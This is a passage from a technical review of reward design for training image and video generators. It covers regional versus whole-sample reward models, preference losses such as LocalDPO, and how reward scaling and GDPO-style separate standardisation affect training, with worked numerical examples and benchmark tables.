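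To test the regional annotations, they trained a second version on the same data source with only the whole-image scores. On EditReward-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge image edits, the overall score was 0.760 with regional annotations and 0.699 without. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.562. Most of the improvement came in judging consistency, which rose from 0.514 to 0.621. Judging whether an edit follows the prompt improved less, from 0.627 to 0.648. On MMRB2, the overall score rose from 0.583 to 0.615.

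Learning to score regions made the model better at judging whole images. The benchmarks used only SFReward's whole-image scores, so they don't measure how accurate the regional scores are. Measuring that would require comparing the model's score for each box with human scores, as Wang and colleagues did for patches.

*SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier model from a team with some of the same members, also locates the edited objects but does not score each one separately. Its starting point is that vision-language models judging edits often give little attention to the original image, so they miss unwanted changes. In one example, the older judge EditScore missed that an edit had removed a doctor's face mask and changed the patient's pose.

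SpatialReward first predicts boxes around the edited objects. It then writes an explanation that refers to these boxes, which directs its attention to the same place in the original and edited images. Finally, it gives two scores for the whole image, one for following the instruction and one for consistency with the original. A separate pass scores naturalness and artifacts using only the edited image. Long and colleagues trained the model on 260,000 samples. A larger vision-language model produced the boxes, and GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro produced most of the explanations and scores. They then used reinforcement learning on 7,000 difficult cases to discourage explanations that don't fit the images.

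SpatialReward outperformed EditScore by 11.3% on EditReward-Bench and by 9.1% on MMRB2. When used as the reward for training the image editor OmniGen2, it raised the editor's score on the GEdit-Bench editing benchmark by 0.90 points, twice the gain with GPT-4.1 as the judge. SpatialFlow-GRPO later achieved a similar gain (0.87) on the same editor with separate regional scores, although the two papers used different reward models. A judge that examines regions can evidently improve training substantially even when it returns only one reward.

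Boxes fit objects better than a grid does, but they have their own problems:

- They can overlap. Where they do, Yang and colleagues average the training signals of all the boxes that cover a position.
- A rectangle around a person or a tree also contains part of the background.
- Some edits have no particular place. Almost a tenth of SFReward's training edits change the style or the image as a whole.
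- All unedited areas share one score. If an edit accidentally gives a bystander a third hand, the background score may fall, but it won't show where the hand is.

The last problem would be worse in ordinary text-to-image generation, where there is no original image and the prompt may mention only a few of the things in the picture.

### Damaged parts of real videos

LocalDPO builds preference pairs without scoring them. It takes a real video as the winner and makes the loser by having the generator repaint part of it. Huang and colleagues assume the real version of that part is better, so no annotator or reward model has to compare the two. Each pair needs only one generated video, whereas the ordinary DPO pairs in the paper's comparison needed three per prompt.

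An algorithm first chooses a region by placing six to eight points around a circle, moving each a random distance towards or away from the centre, and joining them with Bézier curves, which are smooth curves set by a few control points. It then stretches the shape independently in each direction, to between a third and all of the frame's height and width, and puts it in a random place. The shape moves and rotates randomly in later frames. The result is a mask $M$ over the latent, with 1 inside the shape and 0 outside.

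Next, the generator repaints the masked part. Huang and colleagues add noise to the latent of the real video, between 75% and 95% of the way to the last noise step, and let the pretrained model remove it step by step. After every step, they keep the model's result only inside the mask:

$$z_{t-1} = M \odot \hat z_{t-1} + (1-M) \odot z^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$$

Here $\hat z_{t-1}$ is the model's partly denoised latent, $z^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$ is the original latent with the matching amount of noise, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. Both latents have the same noise level, so the model can continue denoising their combination normally. The finished clip keeps the original content outside the mask, while the masked region often has the kind of blur, distortion or flicker that this generator produces.

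The regional loss compares prediction errors only inside the mask. For each of the two videos, let

$$\Delta = \frac{N}{|M|}\Big(\|M\odot(y-f_\theta)\|^2 - \|M\odot(y-f_{\text{ref}})\|^2\Big)$$

where $y$ is the correct noise or velocity, $f_\theta$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ are the predictions of the trained and reference models, $N$ is the number of positions in the latent and $|M|$ the number inside the mask. The loss is then

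$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{region}} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(1+\eta)\,[\Delta^w - \Delta^l]\big)$$

This is Diffusion-DPO with two changes. The factor $N/|M|$ corrects for the size of the mask. If the mask covers a fifth of the latent, this factor multiplies the errors by five, so a small region counts as much as a large one. The weight also depends on $\eta$, which rises from 0 for the weakest noise to 1 for the strongest, so the most heavily repainted videos get twice the weight of the most lightly repainted ones.

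The complete objective still has a whole-sample term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{region}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the ordinary preference loss over the whole latent, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ trains the model to denoise the real video. Huang and colleagues added both because overemphasizing local preferences could cause overfitting and harm the videos' overall structure. LocalDPO's whole-sample preference loss uses the same comparison as its regional loss, so it adds no second judgement. In both, the real video wins only because of the repainted region.

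Huang and colleagues trained three generators on 63,000 real clips. The table shows results for prompts from VBench, a general video benchmark. Imaging quality measures technical faults such as blur. The motion score comes from VideoReward, and its values can be compared only within one generator.

| Generator | Training | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
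| CogVideoX-2B | None | 0.659 | 0.628 | 0.774 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.807 |
| | LocalDPO | 0.708 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| CogVideoX-5B | None | 0.663 | 0.611 | 1.601 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 0.653 | 0.595 | 1.550 |
| | LocalDPO | 0.711 | 0.627 | 1.668 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | None | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.547 |
| | Ordinary DPO | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.526 |
| | LocalDPO | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.547 |

LocalDPO gave the best imaging and aesthetic quality on all three models, though the gain on Wan2.1 was small. Its effect on motion was mixed. CogVideoX-2B's motion score fell, including on a second set of prompts with difficult movement. In a study with 20 participants and 50 prompts, people preferred LocalDPO to ordinary DPO and to plain fine-tuning on the real videos, with an average win rate of 89%.

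Ordinary DPO was a weak baseline here. Training with it slightly lowered the overall VideoReward score on all three generators, even though VideoReward had ranked the training pairs. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, ordinary DPO greatly improved everything but motion. The comparison within LocalDPO is more informative. On CogVideoX-2B, training without the regional loss left imaging quality at about 0.65, and adding that loss raised it to 0.708. No run used the regional loss alone, so the contribution of the whole-sample term is unknown.

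Li and colleagues used plain DPO on locally damaged images to reduce anatomical errors, which are a specific kind of fault, whereas the result here concerns imaging quality, which is a general measure. The two papers are consistent if locally damaged pairs are enough to teach a model to avoid a specific fault, while protecting or raising general quality takes a loss that treats the damaged region differently from the rest.

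Huang and colleagues acknowledge that because the masks are placed at random, whatever the video shows, they may miss faces and hands, where people notice faults most. They plan to use models that detect and outline objects to help place the masks. The masks are also large. Even the smallest extends over a third of the frame in each direction, so a region that includes a damaged hand will usually include much else. Finally, the label is correct only if the repainted part is worse than the original. This is very likely for a crowd or a face, but a generator may repaint a patch of clear sky almost perfectly, and training would still treat the result as a failure.

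### Errors measured in 3D

When a video's camera moves through a scene, software can directly measure inconsistencies between views. *Logo* (Ma, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the scene as a cloud of coloured points and divides the space into small cubes called voxels. It then projects the points back into each frame and compares the colour and depth at every pixel with those in the video. A voxel's reprojection error is the average difference over all the pixels that belong to it. The error is high where, say, a door changes shape between two views.

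A 240-frame video typically has about 3,000 voxels, a much finer division than nine patches. The method needs no annotators or model of human taste, but it depends on a neural network, VGGT-Ω, to estimate depth.

The error measures only whether the views agree with each other, so a badly designed door scores well if it looks the same from every angle. Blur lowers the error because soft edges reduce differences in depth, and greyer colours lower it by reducing differences in colour. A generator can therefore improve this reward by making its videos blurrier and greyer, and Ma and colleagues attribute a loss of sharpness and vibrancy in their experiments to this kind of reward hacking. The measure also suits static scenes, because a dog walking across the room would not match a fixed cloud of points and its movement would count as an error.

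### Matching regions across samples

All the training objectives used here compare samples, either a winner with a loser or the members of a group with each other. Comparing regions therefore makes sense only if a region means the same thing in each sample.

A fixed patch often fails this condition. HALO generates the videos for a prompt separately, so the dog can appear in a different patch in each one. Suppose a reward model typically gives faces 2.6 and sky 3.4, because faces are harder to generate. In one clip, the top-left patch contains an unusually good face that scores 2.9. In another, it contains a rather poor sky that scores 3.2. These scores differ more because of what the patches contain than because of how well it was generated. If training compares the two patches, it favors the poor sky and discourages the good face.

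Movement causes the same problem within a clip. When the camera pans or the dog runs, the dog passes through several patches. A fault in its legs then lowers several scores a little, and each patch also contains plenty of intact background.

SpatialFlow-GRPO compares a region's reward only with those of regions that have the same label and come from edits with the same instruction, so a shirt is compared with other versions of that shirt. If a label occurs only once among the samples, or its rewards hardly differ, Yang and colleagues use the whole-image advantage for that region instead. The matching depends on consistent labels, so if SFReward labeled the same region "shirt" in one sample and "jacket" in another, the method would not compare the two.

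LoGo's voxels group pixels from different frames that show the same place, so a region that covers a door, for example, stays with it as the camera moves. Two videos may still show different rooms behind that door. This matters less than it would for a patch score, because the reprojection error compares each video with itself. But a voxel's contents still affect its score, since a crowded bookshelf can produce larger colour errors than a blank wall.

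The closest match comes from making both samples out of one real video. LocalDPO applies the same mask to both videos, which are identical outside it. DenseDPO's clips share the large movements of their source, so the third second of one can be compared with the third second of the other. When Huang and colleagues included DenseDPO in their experiments, they instead generated the two clips from different random seeds and had VideoReward compare them frame by frame, so frames at the same position could show different moments of an action. Their DenseDPO results were close to those of the untrained model on CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.1, but because of this change, they are weak evidence about the original method.

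Close matching also limits what can be learned from a comparison. If two clips have the same layout and movement, the generator can't learn from them to prefer a better layout or more natural movement. It can learn these preferences from clips that differ in those respects, but their regions are harder to match, so comparing whole-sample scores is often the only fair option.

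## Why raw regional and whole-sample scores clash

The simplest way to use both kinds of score is to add them. Suppose there are four clips for one prompt. One reward model scores each whole clip, and another scores its patches. The developers then average each clip's patch scores.

| Clip | Whole-sample score | Mean patch score | Raw sum (rank) | Sum after standardising both (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
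| 1 | 0.27 | 2.4 | 2.67 (2nd) | −0.82 (3rd) |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.1 | 2.38 (3rd) | −1.18 (4th) |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.6 | 2.89 (1st) | +1.81 (1st) |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.30 (4th) | +0.19 (2nd) |

The raw sum ranks the clips in the same order as the patch scores. The whole-sample scores differ by at most 0.03, while the smallest gap between two mean patch scores is 0.1, so the whole-sample scores could not have changed the order. The last column is the sum after standardising each kind of score, which divides the whole-sample scores by their standard deviation of 0.011 and the patch scores by theirs of 0.238. Clip 4, which has the best whole-sample score and the worst patch score, moves from last to second.

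The patch scores are also about two points higher, but this has no effect here because adding a constant to every patch score raises all four sums equally. The spread does matter, and it is 21 times as large for the patch scores.

A small spread in the whole-sample score would do no harm in group-relative training if that score were the only reward, because, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes, multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves its standardised values unchanged. It becomes a problem when developers add two rewards before standardising, because both are then divided by the same standard deviation.

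### Where the differences in spread come from

Reward models use different rating ranges. VideoScore gives 1 to 4 points, while SFReward gives each edited region up to 25. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* warns that simply adding rewards with different scales can make the total unstable and hard to optimise. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise assumes that inconsistent reward distributions are the main difficulty in training on several image rewards. However, the range doesn't determine how much the scores vary within it. A model that can give 1 to 4 points but scores nearly every clip between 2.4 and 2.6 has less spread than one that uses the full range from 0 to 1.

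Models with the same range can also differ in calibration, meaning how their scores relate to the judgements they predict. In a Bradley-Terry model, a larger score difference means that people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring sample. If annotators mostly agree about whole clips but often disagree about small patches, a model trained on whole clips will learn larger differences than one trained on patches. Models trained to minimise squared error, such as HALO's patch model, also give scores closer to the average when they predict their labels less well. If scores and labels have a correlation of 0.6, the best fit has about 0.6 times the spread of the labels.

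Wang and colleagues built their patch model from VideoScore partly to keep the two sets of scores similar in scale and distribution. They suspect that a mismatch contributed to HALO's weaker results when PickScore or HPSv2 was the whole-video model.

Averaging changes the spread even when all the scores come from one model. Suppose a clip has $n$ regions, and each region's score has variance $s^2$ across the clips for a prompt. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of any two regions, which is positive if clips that are good in one place tend to be good elsewhere. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances, an identity that Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use to analyse combined rewards. Here there are $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho s^2$. Taking the mean divides the sum by $n$, and therefore its variance by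 $n^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2}{n^2} = s^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

For a 3 by 3 grid, this gives the following standard deviations:

| | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | $1.00s$ | $1.00s$ |
| Mean of nine patches | $0.33s$ | $0.75s$ |
| Sum of nine patches | $3.00s$ | $6.71s$ |

As the number of regions grows, the standard deviation of their mean approaches $s\sqrt\rho$. If a video has 3,000 voxels and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the mean varies only about a third as much as a single voxel. In LoGo, Ma and colleagues define the whole-sample reward as the average reprojection error over all pixels and frames, so the regional and whole-sample rewards can differ greatly in spread even though they come from the same measurements.

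The table also shows what happens if developers add the patch scores instead of averaging them. Even if they standardise each patch score first, the total still varies more than the whole-sample score. Nine patch scores that each have a standard deviation of 1, with pairwise correlations of 0.5, add up to a total with a standard deviation of 6.7, compared with 1 for the whole-sample score.

When regions come from boxes, their number can vary between samples. An edited image with four regions scoring 17 each would get a total of 68, while one with three regions scoring 20 each would get 60. A detector that split one object into two boxes could therefore raise the reward. In this case the offset matters too, because each additional region adds its average score to the total.

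Area has a similar effect inside a training loss. Diffusion-DPO sums squared errors over the latent, so a region that covers a ninth of it supplies about a ninth of the total if the errors are evenly spread. *Place-it-R1* averages the errors within the inserted object's region, so the size of the regional term does not grow with the object. For image editing, Yang and colleagues compromise between averaging over all positions and treating regions equally by weighting each region in proportion to its area raised to the power 0.7. If a shirt covers 10% of an image and the background covers the rest, the shirt gets 10% of the weight when averaging over all positions, 50% when the two regions are treated equally, and about 18% with their method.

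The balance between regional and whole-sample scores can also depend on the noise level. Diffusion-DPO's implicit reward is based on how much better the trained model denoises a sample than the reference model does. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the average size of this reward varies across denoising steps. To compensate, the paper trains more often on the steps where the reward is small and gives them more weight. If the regional and whole-sample terms change differently from step to step, a weight that balances them at one noise level will not balance them at another.

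### Why a fixed weight is only a partial cure

Developers can multiply the regional score by a mixing weight before adding it to the whole-sample score. The regional score's influence on the ranking then depends on its standard deviation times the weight. In the four-clip example, a weight of 0.5 would still give the patch scores a standard deviation of 0.119, more than ten times that of the whole-sample scores. A weight of about 0.047 would make the two standard deviations equal.

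That weight may not stay right as the generator improves, because its clips may become more alike in local quality. If the standard deviation of the patch scores fell from 0.238 to 0.08, the weight of 0.047 would give those scores only a third of the influence of the whole-sample scores.

This can happen quickly. In an experiment with language models in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers to maths problems for being correct and for staying within a length limit. The length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps. After that, nearly all answers received the same length reward, so there were almost no differences for its weight to multiply. In a larger model, lowering this weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that models tend to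 maximise the easier reward first. A regional reward for a fault that is easy to fix might behave the same way.

The weights also differ between generators. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) combines HPS and CLIP scores in a ratio of 1:1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.7:1.4 for FLUX.1-dev, following the settings of an earlier method.

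Standardising both scores gives them the same spread but changes what the weights mean. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding standardised rewards with weights $w_k$ is equivalent to weighting the raw rewards by $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$. In the four-clip example, equal weights after standardisation make a whole-sample point worth 21 patch points. This ratio changes whenever either spread changes. While the spreads drift, developers can therefore hold constant either each score's influence on the ranking or the relative value of a raw point, but not both.

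Correlation between the scores also makes the weights harder to set. If patch and whole-sample scores both rise when a clip is good overall, their sum counts overall quality twice and gives less weight to the local differences that patch scores were added to capture. When Olaleye and colleagues trained a language model to use software tools, they estimated that such overlaps accounted for 34% of the sum's variance with two rewards and 57% with four.

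### What a dominant score does to an update

In group-relative training, a dominant score can reverse the direction of an update. The raw sums in the four-clip example give advantages of +0.47, −0.77, +1.40 and −1.11. Standardising both scores before adding them gives −0.71, −1.02, +1.56 and +0.16. Training on the raw sums would make clip 1 more probable and clip 4 less probable, while training on the standardised scores would do the opposite. The raw sum correlates at −0.29 with the whole-sample score, so training on it would tend to favour clips that look worse as a whole. Hu and colleagues give a similar example with three rewards, one of which accounts for 91.1% of the total variance but is only weakly correlated with the other two.

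A shared standard deviation can also be too small. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that negative covariance between rewards pushes it towards zero. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Dividing by this number enlarges whatever remains after the scores nearly cancel, including noise. This can happen when regional and whole-sample scores often favour different clips, even if their scales match.

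Some developers subtract the group's mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the advantages depends on the scale of the reward. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-use task with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The smaller model used the correct format in 76% of its outputs with the division and in none without it, which they attribute to unstable training.

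Scale may be a more specific explanation. Dividing both rewards by a shared standard deviation preserves their balance within a group but changes how much each group counts relative to others. When all answers in a group are equally correct, only the format reward distinguishes them, and the division scales up its differences to a standard deviation of one. Without the division, such a group has little effect compared with groups whose correctness rewards differ by several points.

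The same thing happens when developers add two losses. Suppose the gradient of the regional loss is 21 times as long as that of the whole-sample loss, and the two are at right angles. The combined gradient then points less than 3 degrees away from the regional one. Lowering the learning rate or limiting the length of the combined gradient doesn't change its direction, because each method shrinks both parts by the same factor.

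In Diffusion-DPO, scale also determines when a term has its effect. The loss has the form $-\log\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ measures how far training has separated the winner from the loser and $k$ is the scale of the term. This loss pushes $\Delta$ up with strength $k\,(1-\sigma(k\Delta))$.

| Scale of the term | Push at $\Delta = 0$ | Push at $\Delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 10$ | 5.00 | 0.07 |
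| $k = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The term with the larger scale is ten times as strong at the start, but it soon saturates and becomes the weaker of the two. If both terms share one sigmoid, the larger one can also nearly eliminate the other's gradient. For example, the regional term might contribute +5 to the argument while the whole-sample term contributes −1 because the model still ranks the whole samples incorrectly. The whole-sample term alone would give a gradient factor of 0.73, but the two together give 0.018, so training barely corrects the mistake.

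DiffusionNFT's clipped rewards can saturate too. If developers set the normalising constant $Z$ to 0.011 to suit the whole-sample scores and then added raw patch scores, the four clips would get values of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Training would treat clips 1 and 3 the same, even though clip 3 is better on both measures. With $Z = 0.235$, the standard deviation of the raw sums, clipping affects only clips 3 and 4. But the full range of whole-sample scores, from 0.27 to 0.30, then changes the final value by only 0.06.

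### Noise and real disagreement

Multiplying a regional score by a constant can fix a difference in scale, but it doesn't remove noise or resolve the conflict when the score correctly reflects a fault in a clip that is better as a whole. Rescaling also never changes which of two clips a score ranks higher, so a difference in scale cannot explain why HALO's patch and whole-video scores so often ranked different clips higher.

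Noise adds to a score's spread, so it can give an unreliable score more influence in a raw sum. Suppose the patch scores in the four-clip example, which have a standard deviation of 0.238, combine true quality differences with a standard deviation of 0.13 and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. The errors then make up about 70% of the variance. Standardisation reduces the patch scores' influence relative to the whole-sample scores, but errors still make up about 70% of the patch scores' variance.

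Standardisation can also enlarge noise when the samples in a group are nearly equal in quality. If the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true differences have one of 0.3, errors account for 10% of the variance. In a group whose true differences have a standard deviation of only 0.03, they account for 92%. After standardisation, both groups have the same spread and influence training equally. A reward model trained with squared error gives scores close to the average when it cannot predict its labels well, but standardisation spreads these scores out again.

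*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a reward model trained on preferences, omitting the division improved the quality and variety of the text. The division made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the estimated gradient. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it if nothing else changes.

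Some disagreement between scores is real and would remain even if the scores were perfectly accurate. For example, *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* notes that training for attractive images often makes them match their prompts less well, because aesthetic reward models don't use the text. Yang and colleagues warn that using regional scores alone can weaken an image's composition and naturalness.

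LoGo's experiments support this concern. Sharpness and vibrancy declined when Ma and colleagues trained on the regional reward alone, so a mismatch between reward scales cannot have caused the decline. Training on the whole-sample average of the same error largely preserved quality.

When two rewards really conflict, changing their weights only shifts the balance between them. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to turn recorded notes into music programs, with one reward for reproducing the notes and another for readable code. Both rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, and the team standardised them separately during training. Even so, giving readability more weight made the programs less faithful to the music, because listing every note is accurate but hard to read.

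Developers can separate noise from disagreement by collecting several independent judgements of the same clips. Random errors shrink with more judgements, but real disagreements remain, and so does any consistent bias in a reward model. Some of the judgements therefore have to come from people. In the four-clip example, the developers might find that clip 4 does have a second tail and that its low patch score is correct. They would then have to decide how much weight to give that fault, since the clip also has the best whole-sample score in the group.

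## Putting both scores on a common scale

### A shared origin and range

Wang and colleagues dealt with the difference in scale before training the generator. They derived HALO's patch model from VideoScore and converted the patch model's training labels from 0–10 to VideoScore's range of 1–4. A linear conversion turns a label $g$ into $1 + 0.3g$, which multiplies the standard deviation of the labels by 0.3.

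The conversion fixes the ends of the range, but the spread still depends on how much of the range each scorer uses. The paper shows patch scores for two clips, with nine scores each from the annotators and GPT-4o. In one clip, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.19. In the other, the standard deviation is 0.10 for the annotators and 0.43 for GPT-4o, even though both scored on the same 1–4 scale. These figures measure spread across the patches of one clip, whereas training compares clips for the same prompt, but a shared range doesn't equalise the spread there either.

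Wang and colleagues indirectly tested whether the shared origin matters. They kept the patch model but used PickScore or HPSv2 instead of VideoScore to score whole clips. HALO's average score on five VBench measures fell from 68.49 to 64.27 with PickScore and 64.63 with HPSv2, not far above the generator's 63.45 before training. A mismatch in scale may have contributed, but PickScore and HPSv2 also score each frame separately and can miss faults in movement. Wang and colleagues didn't test rescaled PickScore or HPSv2 scores, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

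Deriving both scores from a common source adds little work, since the developers need a regional reward model anyway. But this sets the scales only once, and the spreads of the two scores can diverge as the generator improves.

### Standardising each score separately

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published in January 2026, recomputes the scales for every group of samples. It is a version of group-relative training for several rewards. Ordinary group-relative training adds the rewards and then standardises the total, whereas GDPO standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results. For a whole-sample score $g$ and a regional score $p$, the advantage of sample $i$ would be

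$$A_i = w_g\,\frac{g_i - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)} + w_p\,\frac{p_i - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)}$$

With both weights at 1, this gives the standardised sums in the four-clip example. The weights have to multiply the standardised scores, as they do here. A weight applied to the raw score has no effect, because it also multiplies the score's standard deviation, and dividing by that standard deviation cancels the weight.

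Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with groups of two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so an answer's total reward is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages when adding first | Advantages with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of samples. In the second row, one answer scores higher than the other on both rewards. The gap between the totals and their standard deviation are both twice as large as in the first row, so ordinary training gives the same advantages in both cases. GDPO gives the better answer +0.71 for each reward on which it scores higher.

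Both methods rank the same answer first here. GDPO only gives the second group more weight in the update. In larger groups, it can also change the ranking when the rewards have different spreads.

The paper also says that GDPO keeps a useful signal when three answers all have a total reward of 1, for example because one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Each reward does produce non-zero advantages, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer. The same would happen with a regional and a whole-sample score if their advantages within a group were exact opposites.

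#### The batch-wise step

After adding the standardised rewards, GDPO standardises the result once more, this time over the whole batch $B$, which contains the groups for many prompts:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_B(A)}{\text{std}_B(A) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean changes nothing, because the advantages in each group already average zero. The division keeps the updates at a steady size however many rewards there are. Without it, the sum of two uncorrelated standardised rewards would have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the sum of nine would have a standard deviation of 3. All groups share the same divisor, so a group with totals of 0 and 2 still counts twice as much as one with totals of 0 and 1. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some runs failed to converge.

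Nine separately standardised patch scores would still outweigh one whole-sample score after the batch-wise step, because the final division shrinks all the scores equally. To balance the two, developers would have to average the patch scores and then standardise the average, or give each patch a smaller weight.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* says GDPO prevents negative covariance between rewards from shrinking the divisor. This is true of the within-group divisors, because each is computed from a single reward. But the batch-wise divisor is the standard deviation of a sum of rewards, so negative covariance across the batch can still shrink it.

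#### Results on language models

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with ordinary group-relative training on three tasks. They rewarded models for correct calls and correct format in the tool-use task, and for correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the maths task. The table shows the tool-use results, averaged over five runs, and the results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems.

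| Test and model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, GDPO | Rule broken, ordinary | Rule broken, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

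"Rule broken" is the share of outputs with the wrong format or too many tokens. GDPO was better on both goals in every row, but AIME is its most favourable maths test. Across five maths tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than ordinary training in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It broke the length limit less often in all fifteen. On AIME, both methods shortened answers but lost some accuracy. The untrained DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 55.4% of the problems, but 85.6% of its answers were too long.

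The third task was writing code. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four benchmarks. When the team added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly the same pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often.

Other teams have used the same approach with rewards that differ more in kind. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model that fills in many tokens at once. One reward was −1 or 1 for accuracy, and the other was the average number of tokens decoded per pass, a measure of speed. The team found that the coarse accuracy reward tended to obscure finer differences in speed. Standardising the two rewards separately left fewer pairs of answers with almost equal advantages. Without separate standardisation, the total reward on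 a set of school maths problems rose more slowly and reached a lower peak.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models to caption images using three continuous scores, for correctness, completeness and language. They report better captions with GDPO than with ordinary group-relative training. They also prove that adding the scores before scaling them makes all captions with the same total equivalent for the optimiser, whatever their individual scores. GDPO can also produce ties, because it too reduces the scores to one number, but it first weights them according to their spread in the group.

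*AesCode* (2026), which trains a model to write code that renders like a reference image, has seven rewards that apply only to certain outputs. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each reward over only the outputs to which that reward applies. It then averages the advantages for each output, so an output doesn't gain simply because more rewards apply to it. Regional rewards also apply to only some samples when an object is missing from the others.

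#### Uses in image and video training

Rewards for images also differ in spread. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a paper on training a generator for virtual clothes fitting, tracks how much each reward varies within a group. A score for "source integrity" varied least in all three training stages the paper examined, and so had the least influence on the advantages.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses a variant of GDPO's standardisation with DiffusionNFT. Its rewards are a human-preference score, the share of requested content that appears in the image, and the share of unwanted additions that the image avoids. Each training step generates a group of 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The method standardises each reward over all 1,152 images and adds the rewards with equal weights, including the last only for prompts that call for strict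 adherence. It then subtracts each group's mean from the sums and divides by the standard deviation of the batch.

The final model scored 69 points above its base model, FLUX.2-dev, in blind comparisons by users of the Arena leaderboard. This gain can't be credited to the standardisation alone. The paper's ablations test several other parts of the method, such as the rule for when to apply the additions reward, but none removes the standardisation.

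*Geo-Align* (2026) trains a video generator to follow a given camera path and standardises each of its five rewards separately. Two of these rewards measure the camera's rotation and translation.

GDPO's experiments used language models with several whole-sample rewards, and these image and video methods also score complete samples. Using GDPO to combine a regional score with a whole-sample score therefore extrapolates from this work. The arithmetic would be the same, but a regional score may be much noisier than a check on an answer's format.

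### Making one reward conditional on another

Standardisation doesn't stop a model from maximising an easy reward first, as happened with the length reward in the maths experiments. Liu and colleagues found that a conditional reward worked better than changing the weights. In general form, an easier reward counts only if a more important one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = r_{\text{easy}} \times \mathbf{1}[\,r_{\text{main}} \ge t\,]$$

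The last factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

For the maths problems, an answer received the length reward only if it was also correct. Under the original rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both scored 1. Under the conditional rule, the short wrong answer scored 0, the long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2, so the model could no longer gain by giving up on a problem quickly.

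The table shows the effect on DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME results.

| Length reward | Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | Ordinary | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | Ordinary | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

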